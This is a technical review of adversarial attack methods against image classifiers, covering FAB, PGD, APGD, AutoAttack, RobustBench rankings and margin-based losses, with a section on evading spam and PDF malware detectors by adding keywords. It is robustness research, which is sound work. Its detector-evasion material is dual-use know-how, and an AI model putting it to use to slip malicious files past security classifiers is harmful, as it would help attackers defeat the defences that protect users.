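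Each step solves a small optimisation problem. With x₀ for the original image, x for the current point and b for the gradient of the logit margin at x,

minimise ‖x + δ − x₀‖ such that m(x) + b·δ = 0 and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r, keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first condition puts the new point on the linear approximation of the boundary. The second keeps the step short enough for the approximation to hold, and r is the attack's only important setting. The attack uses the margin to locate the boundary, without maximizing it.

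In ℓ2, the attack generally came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the attack's median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN. On a distilled network, the three medians ranged only from 1.07 to 1.09. The larger differences on the first network fit the view that gradients near its training images are a poor guide for attacks.

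Brendel and colleagues write that their attack needs virtually no tuning and that the extra optimisation adds little to the running time. Pintor and colleagues found exceptions to both claims. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the Brendel–Bethge attack changed a median of 8 pixels when they tuned its settings for each image, but 152 when they used the same settings throughout. FMN's median rose from 9 to 33. The two attacks took about the same time per query in ℓ2, but Brendel–Bethge took two to four times as long in ℓ∞ on most of the networks.

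### Boundary walks without gradients

Brendel and colleagues took the idea of walking along the boundary from an earlier attack that uses only the predicted label. Two papers from 2026 improve different parts of such attacks.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves the walk into the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into codes and reconstructs them. If z₀ is the code of the original image x₀ and G is the reconstruction, a code z stands for the image

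x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀), clipped to the valid pixel range.

Subtracting G(z₀) ensures that the code z₀ gives back exactly the original image, even if the autoencoder reconstructs that image poorly. The attack moves away from z₀ in a random direction until the label changes, then uses a binary search to find the boundary. It tests random codes nearby to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and uses this estimate to find a new boundary point. Each test uses a query, and the number of tests grows with the square root of the iteration number. Codes that are close together can still produce images that are far apart.

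*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) addresses how to choose the first direction. The candidates are perturbations made with a block-based cosine transform, and the best block size depends on the image and the model. The attack compares all candidates at the same perturbation size, because finding each one's exact distance to the boundary by binary search would take many queries. This fixed-budget test is enough because the attacker only needs to know which candidate is closest to the boundary. If the attack still can't separate some candidates after a set number of rounds, it picks one of them at random.

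### FAB: DeepFool with a pull back to the original

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, correct DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. Their attack, FAB, linearises the boundary at the current point x and picks the nearest wrong class as DeepFool does. It then projects both x and the original image x₀ onto that linearised boundary and takes a weighted average:

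x ← (1 − w)·P(x) + w·P(x₀).

P finds the nearest point on the linearised boundary that has valid pixel values. The weight w is d(x) / (d(x) + d(x₀)), where d is the distance to the linearised boundary, and w is capped at 0.1 in most experiments. w is small when x is very close to the boundary, because the approximation is accurate near x and less so near x₀.

After every misclassification, FAB moves the point 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there. Suppose the original image is (0, 0), the boundary is the line x₁ = 0.5 and the current point is (0.4, 0.3). DeepFool would go to (0.5, 0.3), at distance 0.583. FAB's weight is 0.1/0.6, which the cap reduces to 0.1, so its next point is (0.5, 0.27). The step back leads to (0.45, 0.243), and the next projection to (0.5, 0.221), at distance 0.547. Each further round reduces x₂ by about 18%, and the distance approaches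 the true value of 0.5. Without the step back, the point would stay on the line, where the weight is zero, and make no more progress.

The full attack also overshoots slightly, by 5% on the small datasets, to cross curved boundaries. It finishes with three steps of a modified binary search between the best adversarial example and the original. Finding the nearest wrong class requires the gradients of all logits, which takes a lot of computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that targets one likely wrong class at a time.

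### Why rescaling the logits does not affect FAB

Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same adversarial example if someone multiplies all the logits by a positive number k. At the starting point, the gap between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit becomes k times as large, and so does the gradient of that gap. The linearised boundary consists of the points z where

gap + gradient·(z − x) = 0.

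Both terms have grown by the same factor k, so the same points satisfy the equation. The distance to this boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient, so k cancels and FAB picks the same class. The remaining operations use only distances, projections and the predicted label, none of which change, so the attack arrives at the same next point. The same argument applies there. The final search uses the logits only in a ratio of gaps, so k cancels again. Adding a constant to all logits also has no effect, because it doesn't change the gaps or gradients.

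The same reasoning applies to FMN when it uses the logit margin, because its first radius is a ratio in which k cancels, it normalises its gradients, and afterwards only the sign of the margin affects the radius. The reasoning does not fully apply to DDN, because its cross-entropy gradient mixes the gradients for all wrong classes, and rescaling the logits changes their proportions.

Croce and Hein compared PGD and FAB on a published CIFAR-10 defence with a new training loss. At an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% robust accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any rescaling or tuning.

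The proof rules out only one cause of failure, and FAB can still get stuck for other reasons. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy was 81% under FAB and 65% under PGD, with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.325 and 100 restarts each. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the same network's robust accuracy was 0.2% under FAB and 58% under PGD.

### Letting the penalty weight change during the run

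An attack can also keep the penalty and drop only the search. A Lagrangian is the sum of an objective and a weighted constraint, with the weight treated as a variable to solve for. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the attack as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation to make the Lagrangian small and the other chooses the weight to make it large. Both players move at every iteration, whereas Carlini and Wagner complete a whole optimisation before changing the weight c.

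The first player needs a gradient, so it uses a smooth loss, log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the logit margin. The second player's update depends only on whether the classifier errs. It increases the penalty for correct classification by a multiplicative factor after a failure and decreases it the same way after a success. In the linear example from the previous section, the attack needed a c of at least 0.2. With the loss used there, a run that starts at 0.1 would fail, raise c past 0.2, succeed and lower it again. DDN and FMN use the same feedback to adjust a radius. Because the two players have different objectives, Matyasko and Chau can only rely on a weaker kind of equilibrium than in ordinary two-player game theory.

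Their basic attack, PDGD, follows the gradient of the whole Lagrangian, including the norm. This works well for ℓ2, but ℓ1 and ℓ∞ have kinks, and ℓ0 has no useful gradient. The second version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between a smaller norm and staying close to the current perturbation. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) and a penalty of 0.05, the operators give:

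| Perturbation norm | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | sets changes below √(2 × 0.05), about 0.32, to zero | (0, −0.4) |
| ℓ1 | reduces every change by 0.05 | (0.25, −0.35) |
| ℓ2 | shortens the whole perturbation by 0.05 | (0.27, −0.36) |
| ℓ∞ | reduces the largest changes | (0.3, −0.35) |

For colour images, the ℓ0 version groups the three values of each pixel, so it minimises the number of changed pixels.

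*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adapts another standard method, the augmented Lagrangian, which normally solves an inner problem for a fixed weight, or multiplier, then updates the multiplier and solves the inner problem again. The paper reports that this standard form is too slow to compete with existing attacks. Its attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together, without waiting for the inner problem to converge. It smooths the multiplier with a moving average to limit the effect of any single iteration, and it adapts the learning rate to the distance measure. Because ALMA doesn't need a projection onto a ball, it can also minimise measures of visual difference such as SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, and LPIPS, which compares their features in a neural network.

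### Changing as few values as possible

The ℓ0 norm is difficult for all gradient methods because it counts changes regardless of their size. Shrinking a change from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves the count the same, so the gradient does not push the change closer to zero. Hard thresholding, the ℓ0 operator in PDPGD, either keeps a change in full or removes it. For their ℓ0 runs of PDPGD, Scionis and colleagues replaced this operator with one for a smoother penalty, which gave sparser results.

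The attack σ-zero makes the count itself smooth. In place of the number of non-zero changes, it uses

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + …, with a small positive σ.

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) scores 1.98, compared with a true count of 2 changed values. The stand-in has a gradient, so the attack can minimise it together with a margin loss. This gradient pushes small changes towards zero and has almost no effect on large ones.

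Gradient steps rarely make a change exactly zero, so σ-zero also sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier is wrong and lowers it when the classifier is right, much as FMN adjusts its radius. The largest ℓ0 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues gives σ-zero 8,500 of its 12,000 queries.

### Tuning FMN for each model

Mura and colleagues examined how much FMN's results depend on its default settings. They rebuilt the attack with interchangeable parts, giving 12 combinations of three losses (cross-entropy, the logit margin, and DLR, a rescaled logit margin), three optimisers, and two step-size schedules for the optimiser that needs one. They also dropped the linear estimate and started with an unlimited radius, because the estimate saved some queries at the beginning but hardly changed the final result.

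They tested these combinations in ℓ∞ on 12 robust models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. For each model and combination, they tried 32 groups of settings, such as learning rate and momentum, and kept the group with the smallest median distance. They chose most of the groups by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next.

On CIFAR-10, gradient descent with a cosine schedule and the DLR loss ranked among the top three combinations for all nine models and first for six. The original FMN differs from this combination mainly in its loss and its untuned settings. On ImageNet, the plain logit margin ranked first for two of the three models. The choice of combination also mattered more on ImageNet, where the third-best distance for one model was 26% larger than the best, while the top three were within 3% of one another on every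 CIFAR-10 model.

On separate test images, the top-ranked combination lowered the measured robust accuracy of all 12 models by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with default FMN. Mura and colleagues also report better results than APGD on all but two models, but for CIFAR-10 they count whichever of three combinations did best on the test images. With only the top-ranked combination, tuned FMN beats the better of two APGD versions on seven models, ties on one and loses on four, by at most 0.6 points.

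Tuning one combination took about 4.4 minutes on a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack, so tuning all 12 takes almost an hour per model. The search must be repeated from scratch for each new model because the best settings differ. For one ImageNet model, the best learning rate, momentum and dampening were all at the upper limits of their search ranges, so higher values may produce stronger attacks.

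## The case for scoring by the largest margin within a budget

A spammer wants the message delivered, and a malware author wants the file to run. Neither gains anything by keeping the changes as small as possible. A security test could therefore limit how much the attacker can change and measure the worst result within that limit. Biggio, Corona and colleagues make this case in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which they first presented in 2013, around the time Szegedy and colleagues were looking for the smallest changes that fool image classifiers.

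### The argument from spam and malware

The classifier in the 2013 paper has two classes and one score g, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x, the attacker has to

minimise g(x′) such that d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures the size of the change, and d_max is the perturbation budget. For a malicious input, g is the counterpart of the logit margin, so minimising g maximises the wrong-class margin.

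Biggio and colleagues concede that any negative score is enough to fool the classifier. But if an attack only just crosses the boundary, the operator can stop it by moving the threshold slightly. Suppose a filter blocks every message with a score above 0. A message that scores −0.01 gets through until the operator lowers the threshold to −0.05. A message that scores −3 still gets through, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably block a lot of legitimate mail. A larger margin also helps an attacker who has only an estimate of g. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applies the same reasoning to Android malware and equates the lowest possible score with the best chance of evading detection.

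The limit d_max reflects how difficult the changes are for the attacker and has little to do with what a person would notice. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Removing an object from a PDF file can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allow only additions, and d_max limits the number of added keywords.

The researchers trained classifiers to separate 500 malicious PDFs from 500 harmless ones by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. They set the thresholds so that 0.5% of harmless files would trigger a false alarm. With 5 to 10 added keywords, almost every malicious file got past the linear classifier. The attack was much less successful against the neural networks, which the researchers traced to a weakness in the attack itself. The score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so gradient descent stopped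 after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the files towards known legitimate ones, the attack succeeded much more often.

Šrndić and Laskov had reported in the same year that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past a nonlinear detector, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that this attack was suited to linear classifiers, and that Šrndić and Laskov later evaded nonlinear detectors with the gradient attack. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), other researchers have used the same formulation against program files and deep image classifiers.

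### Should adversarial examples be minimal?

Biggio and Roli give the formula for any number of classes. With y for the true class and f for the logits, the attacker has to

maximise max f_j(x′) − f_y(x′) such that d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where the maximum is over all classes j other than y.

This objective is the wrong-class margin. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class instead maximises that class's lead over all the others. The formula also keeps each input value within a permitted range. The attacker can freeze a pixel, such as one in the background, by setting both ends of its range to the pixel's original value.

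Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about these attacks is that "adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed". They trace it to work by Szegedy and colleagues on the stability of networks, for which the smallest harmful change is a natural measure. In a security test, they find it more reasonable to assume that the attacker will use whatever change the limit allows. They add that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences against minimal perturbations, and that such attacks transfer better to other models.

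They also argue that the two kinds of attack support different claims. A robustness curve lets the defender state that accuracy will fall by no more than a certain amount if the perturbation stays below ε. Minimal examples, they write, only support claims about an average level of perturbation. An average can hide how a defence's effect changes with perturbation size. In one of their own experiments, they attacked the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects, and tested a defence that rejects inputs far from the training data. The defence helped against small perturbations but not large ones.

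The argument is correct if the evaluator reports only a mean. For example, ℓ∞ distances cannot exceed 1, so a mean of 0.03 over 100 images could come from 97 images at distance 0 and three at distance 1. A median is more informative. If it is 0.03, at least half of the images withstand every perturbation budget below 0.03, although the other half could fail at any smaller budget. But the argument fails if the evaluator keeps the distance for every image, because the curve that Biggio and Roli ask for can be plotted from those distances.

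The same research group later built the minimum-norm attack FMN and AttackBench, which scores attacks by their robustness curves. In a 2025 keynote, Biggio still listed maximum-confidence evasion among the main contributions of the 2013 paper. The two positions are compatible if finding minimal perturbations is just a way to draw the curve that takes little computation. The objection about shifted thresholds still applies to the minimal examples. An evaluator can address it by measuring the distance to a stricter boundary, where the wrong class must lead by a set amount.

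### Projected gradient descent

Biggio and colleagues solved their problem by gradient descent, with a projection whenever a step went over the limit. The best-known version of this method for neural networks is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network's confidence in the true class falls. Under ℓ∞, projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

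1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the perturbation budget ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value up or down by a fixed step α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result: return any value that has changed by more than ε to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, and if necessary start again from other random points.

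Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the whole perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection shortens it to length ε. The fast gradient sign method is a single ℓ∞ step with α equal to ε.

In the linear example from the first section, the input was (0.5, 1) and the logit margin was 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, or 2.5. Suppose ε is 0.4 and α is 0.15:

| Step | Point after the step | Point after projection | Logit margin |
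|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.35, 0.85) | (0.35, 0.85) | 1.45 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.55) | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.3 |

Further steps lead back to the same point. The attack has used the whole perturbation budget of 0.4, although about 0.36 would have been enough to change the decision.

The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima, and PGD might stop at one well below the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by starting PGD from 100,000 random points per image. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find a much higher loss, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They also trained networks on the examples that PGD found, since an attack that reliably finds the highest loss identifies the errors that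 training should correct.

### APGD: a step size that responds to progress

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so more iterations help little. PGD also does not adapt when progress stops.

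Their version, APGD (for Auto-PGD), starts with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted range. It then checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the checks become more frequent towards the end. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
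- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since.

Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, the first condition for halving the step is met if fewer than 15 of the 19 steps raise the loss. After halving the step, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. With ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16/255 and can fall to an eighth of 1/255 by iteration 93. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the small later ones refine the best result. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which helps the search continue in its earlier direction. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

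Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. The most successful single version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and APGD left 54.0%. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered the averages by more, to 50.4% for PGD and 49.5% for APGD. APGD lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with an extreme step size.

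### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. They recommend it as a minimum for any new defence. Its standard settings are:

| Attack | Search | Length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any error within ε | one run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | an error in a chosen class within ε | nine runs of 100 iterations, one per class |
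| FAB, targeted | the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class | nine runs of 100 iterations, one per class |
| Square Attack | any error within ε, by random changes and without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks fools the model within ε. It tests models at a fixed budget, but it includes a minimum-norm attack, FAB, whose result counts whenever the distance it finds is at most ε.

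The *RobustBench* code documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues gives a small example of how robust accuracy is counted. A CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, leaving 27. APGD with the DLR loss, run only on those 27, fooled it on one more, so robust accuracy was 26 out of 50, or 52%. A simple PGD attack had left robust accuracy at 58%.

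Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts. The networks of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well, with robust accuracy falling from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST. These results fit the conjecture about PGD, but the conjecture fails badly on other networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.5%, while APGD with the DLR loss left 0%.

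The other attacks can also fail badly. FAB found no errors on a network whose robust accuracy fell to 20.4% under Square Attack and to 18.5% under all four attacks together. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its tests because FAB was much less effective against the models it studied. Croce and Hein defend combining the attacks because at least one worked well on every model and different attacks often succeed on different images.

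For models with random components, Croce and Hein excluded FAB from the test because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small variation in the model can undo them. They still report its results for three versions of one such model, where robust accuracy was 63% to 66% under FAB and 7% to 12% under APGD with cross-entropy. Biggio and colleagues had predicted this weakness for attacks that barely cross the boundary, although here the classifier's own randomness, rather than an operator, moves the boundary.

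### RobustBench and its ranking

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at one perturbation budget per list. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues admit to the lists only models that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder.

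Every model goes through AutoAttack, but the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which someone designs for a particular defence. The ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. These are some of the entries in the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, as of April 2026:

| Rank | Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
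| 2 | the same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | the network of Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | an ordinary network | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. It raised the first network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, but an APGD attack adapted to the add-on lowered it to 0.6 points below the original. The neural ODE model would rank fifth if scored by AutoAttack alone. On the CIFAR-100 list, a network with MeanSparse similarly scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an adapted attack.

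Which model ranks first therefore depends on the column used. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks models by AutoAttack and lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while it is second on RobustBench. Bunzel's July 2026 survey covers 186 models from the four lists. The 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ date from 2018 to 2024, so the top of that list had not changed for about two years. All these ranks apply only at the chosen ε and can change at other perturbation budgets.

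### What a success count leaves out

PGD and APGD are designed to maximize the loss, but robust accuracy records only whether the model made an error. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images, with a wrong-class margin of 0.1 on each, and another fools it on 55, with a margin of 10 on each. The first counts as the stronger attack because it gives the lower robust accuracy. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once one of its attacks has fooled the model, however small the margin.

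The margin still helps during the search, because the attack can use it to choose which way to move before it reaches the boundary. Once the attack has crossed the boundary, a larger margin adds nothing to the score.

Ignoring the margin helps when evaluators compare models, because an average of the margins would mostly reflect the scale of each model's logits. But counting successes does not measure what Biggio and colleagues wanted from a larger margin. An image that would stop fooling the model after a slight shift of the threshold counts the same as one that would still fool it after a large shift. The count is still a reasonable way to express an attacker's aim. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, give the share of malicious inputs that get through as one possible goal for an attacker who has no particular input in mind. The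 2013 PDF experiment used the same measure. Its attack minimised the score g, but its results show how many malicious files got past the detector, not how far their scores had fallen.

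## Loss functions that measure the margin

A gradient attack tries to increase a number called the loss, and the choice of loss can decide whether the attack succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, robust accuracy under APGD was 89.5% with one loss and 0% with another. The losses all use the same logits but combine them differently. The running example in this section has four classes with logits (10, 4, 2, 0). The first class is the true one, so the logit margin is 6.

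### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of p_y, the softmax probability of the true class:

CE = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σ exp(f_j), with the sum over all classes j.

Its gradient has one term for each wrong class:

gradient of CE = Σ p_j · gradient of (f_j − f_y), with the sum over all classes j other than y.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore raises the score of every wrong class relative to the true one, and puts most weight on the wrong classes with the highest probabilities. In the example these probabilities are about 0.25%, 0.03% and 0.005%, so the whole gradient is small.

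Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it raises the margin to 60 and lowers the runner-up's probability to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so p_y rounds to exactly 1, as it would with a margin of only about 17. The part of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit is proportional to 1 − p_y, which is now zero. The parts that raise the wrong classes are tiny, and they also round to zero if the original logits are multiplied by twenty. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can work with very small gradients, but a zero gradient gives it no direction. Croce and Hein point out that a large enough factor will always stop PGD in this way.

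Cross-entropy can also fail when the arithmetic is exact, because maximizing it can favor smaller gains by several wrong classes over a larger gain by one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with three classes, whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is true, and the ℓ2 perturbation budget is 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where both wrong classes have gained equally on the true class but still trail it by 0.2. The wrong-class margin is highest at two other points, including (0.57, −0.43), where the third class leads the true class by 0.13. An attack that finds the exact maximum of cross-entropy therefore misses an adversarial example within the budget.

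In this example, multiplying the logits by ten fixes the attack. The softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the wrong class with the largest logit, so cross-entropy peaks at almost the same point as the margin. Cross-entropy therefore works best at a medium scale, because logits that are too large make the gradient vanish and logits that are too small make the attack push all the wrong classes at once.

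### The logit margin as a loss

The simplest alternative is the wrong-class margin, which papers also call the difference of logits or the Carlini–Wagner loss. It is −6 in the example. Its gradient raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the true class's logit with equal weight, whatever their probabilities, so the softmax cannot make it vanish. The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class leads. Croce and Hein note that if an adversarial example exists, the highest value of this loss is therefore positive, and a perfect search would find an error. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. For example, it is 0.92 whenever the true class has a probability of 40%, but the classifier is right if three other classes have 20% each and wrong if one has 60%.

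Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies this loss and its gradient by ten but does not change the gradient's direction, so an attack that normalises its steps takes the same steps. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scaling factor could still mask the gradient.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates another weakness of the loss with a single input value and two classes. The input is 0, and the attack may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true class's logit, and moving left raises the other class's logit. The true class's logit has the steeper slope, so the margin's gradient points right, and the attack ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. The error is on the left, and an attack that only raised the other class's logit would find it.

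The researchers found the same problem in real networks. On four CIFAR-10 defences, PGD succeeded more often when it only raised the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class than when it used the full margin. On one of these defences, an attack could push some images across the boundary by raising the true class's logit. The researchers named label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident, as a major cause.

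The margin decomposition attack has two stages. The first stage raises the highest wrong-class logit on even-numbered restarts and lowers the true class's logit on odd-numbered ones. The second stage starts where the first ended and maximises the full margin. For six of 17 defences, robust accuracy was more than two percentage points lower under this attack than under the best earlier single attack.

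### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that, like the classifier's decisions, stays the same when someone multiplies all the logits by a positive factor or adds a constant to them. Their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, divides the wrong-class margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(f_y − max f_j) / (highest logit − third-highest logit), where the maximum is over all classes j other than y.

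In the example, DLR is −6/(10 − 2) = −0.75. With logits ten times larger, it is −60/80, which is also −0.75. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

The denominator makes the loss higher at points where the runner-up's logit is close to the true class's and the third-largest logit is not. It also allows the loss to rise when the input is no closer to being misclassified. If the third logit in the example falls from 2 to 0, DLR rises from −0.75 to −0.6, but the margin is still 6.

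For a chosen target class t, AutoAttack uses a different denominator:

targeted DLR = −(f_y − f_t) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits).

The change is necessary because the original denominator fails when the target is the third-highest class. In the example, the loss would be −8/8 = −1, and it would stay at −1 wherever the attack moved, as long as the classes kept the same order. With the new denominator, the loss is −0.67 when the target is the second-highest class, −0.89 when it is the third and −1.11 when it is the fourth.

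DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers with only two classes, marked and unmarked ballot bubbles. Some of these classifiers had zero gradients under cross-entropy, so the researchers kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the wrong-class margin, and the attack worked as expected. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) also uses this numerator. In that paper, APGD with cross-entropy could not bring one ballot model to 0% robust accuracy even at an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 255/255. That budget allows any image, including a real image of the other class, so the result shows a failure of the attack and is not evidence of robustness.

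### Two early lessons about scale

In the 2020 AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD with cross-entropy. They took a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits left the network's decisions unchanged but restored the gradients, and the measured robust accuracy fell to a much more realistic level.

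A year later, multiplying the logits exposed a different defence. GAIRAT, short for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, trains on attacked images and gives more weight to those that PGD can fool in fewer steps. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, compared it with two other training methods on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack with cross-entropy:

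| Training method | Original logits | Logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.8% | 68.6% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 43.9% |

GAIRAT had looked seven points more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but its worst result was almost three points lower. Among scaling factors from 0.01 to 100, ten lowered accuracy most for GAIRAT, and the original scale did so for the other two methods. Running PGD for 200 iterations with a very small step barely reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed the problem.

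Hitaj and colleagues explain the result as a case of vanishing gradients and cite the AutoAttack experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits in that experiment, and multiplying them makes vanishing gradients more likely. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted the logit margins of attacked training images, and their results suggest a better explanation. Ordinary adversarial training produced one group of images with small margins and another with large ones, whereas GAIRAT and similar methods produced a single peak near zero. When the logits are that close together, the cross-entropy gradient is spread over many wrong classes, and multiplying the logits by ten would concentrate it, as in the three-class example above.

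### Losses that choose their own scale

Several later losses keep the softmax but control the size of its input logits. MIFPE, a loss from 2023, divides all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy, so the original scale cancels out. It treats the gap as a constant when it takes the gradient. The example's logits become (1.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0), and p_y falls from 99.7% to 55%. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the gap after scaling that makes the main term of the gradient as large as possible, since rounding errors then matter least, and recompute it at every iteration. For the example, the best gap is about 1.3 instead of 1. The new version improves on MIFPE by at most 0.2 points of robust accuracy on any of their 30 models.

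Such rounding errors probably don't explain cross-entropy's weakness on most robust networks, although the researchers attribute it to them. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found an average confidence of only about 67% on most of the CIFAR-10 defences they studied, far below the level at which p_y rounds to 1. Rescaling also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, which may account for much of the gain.

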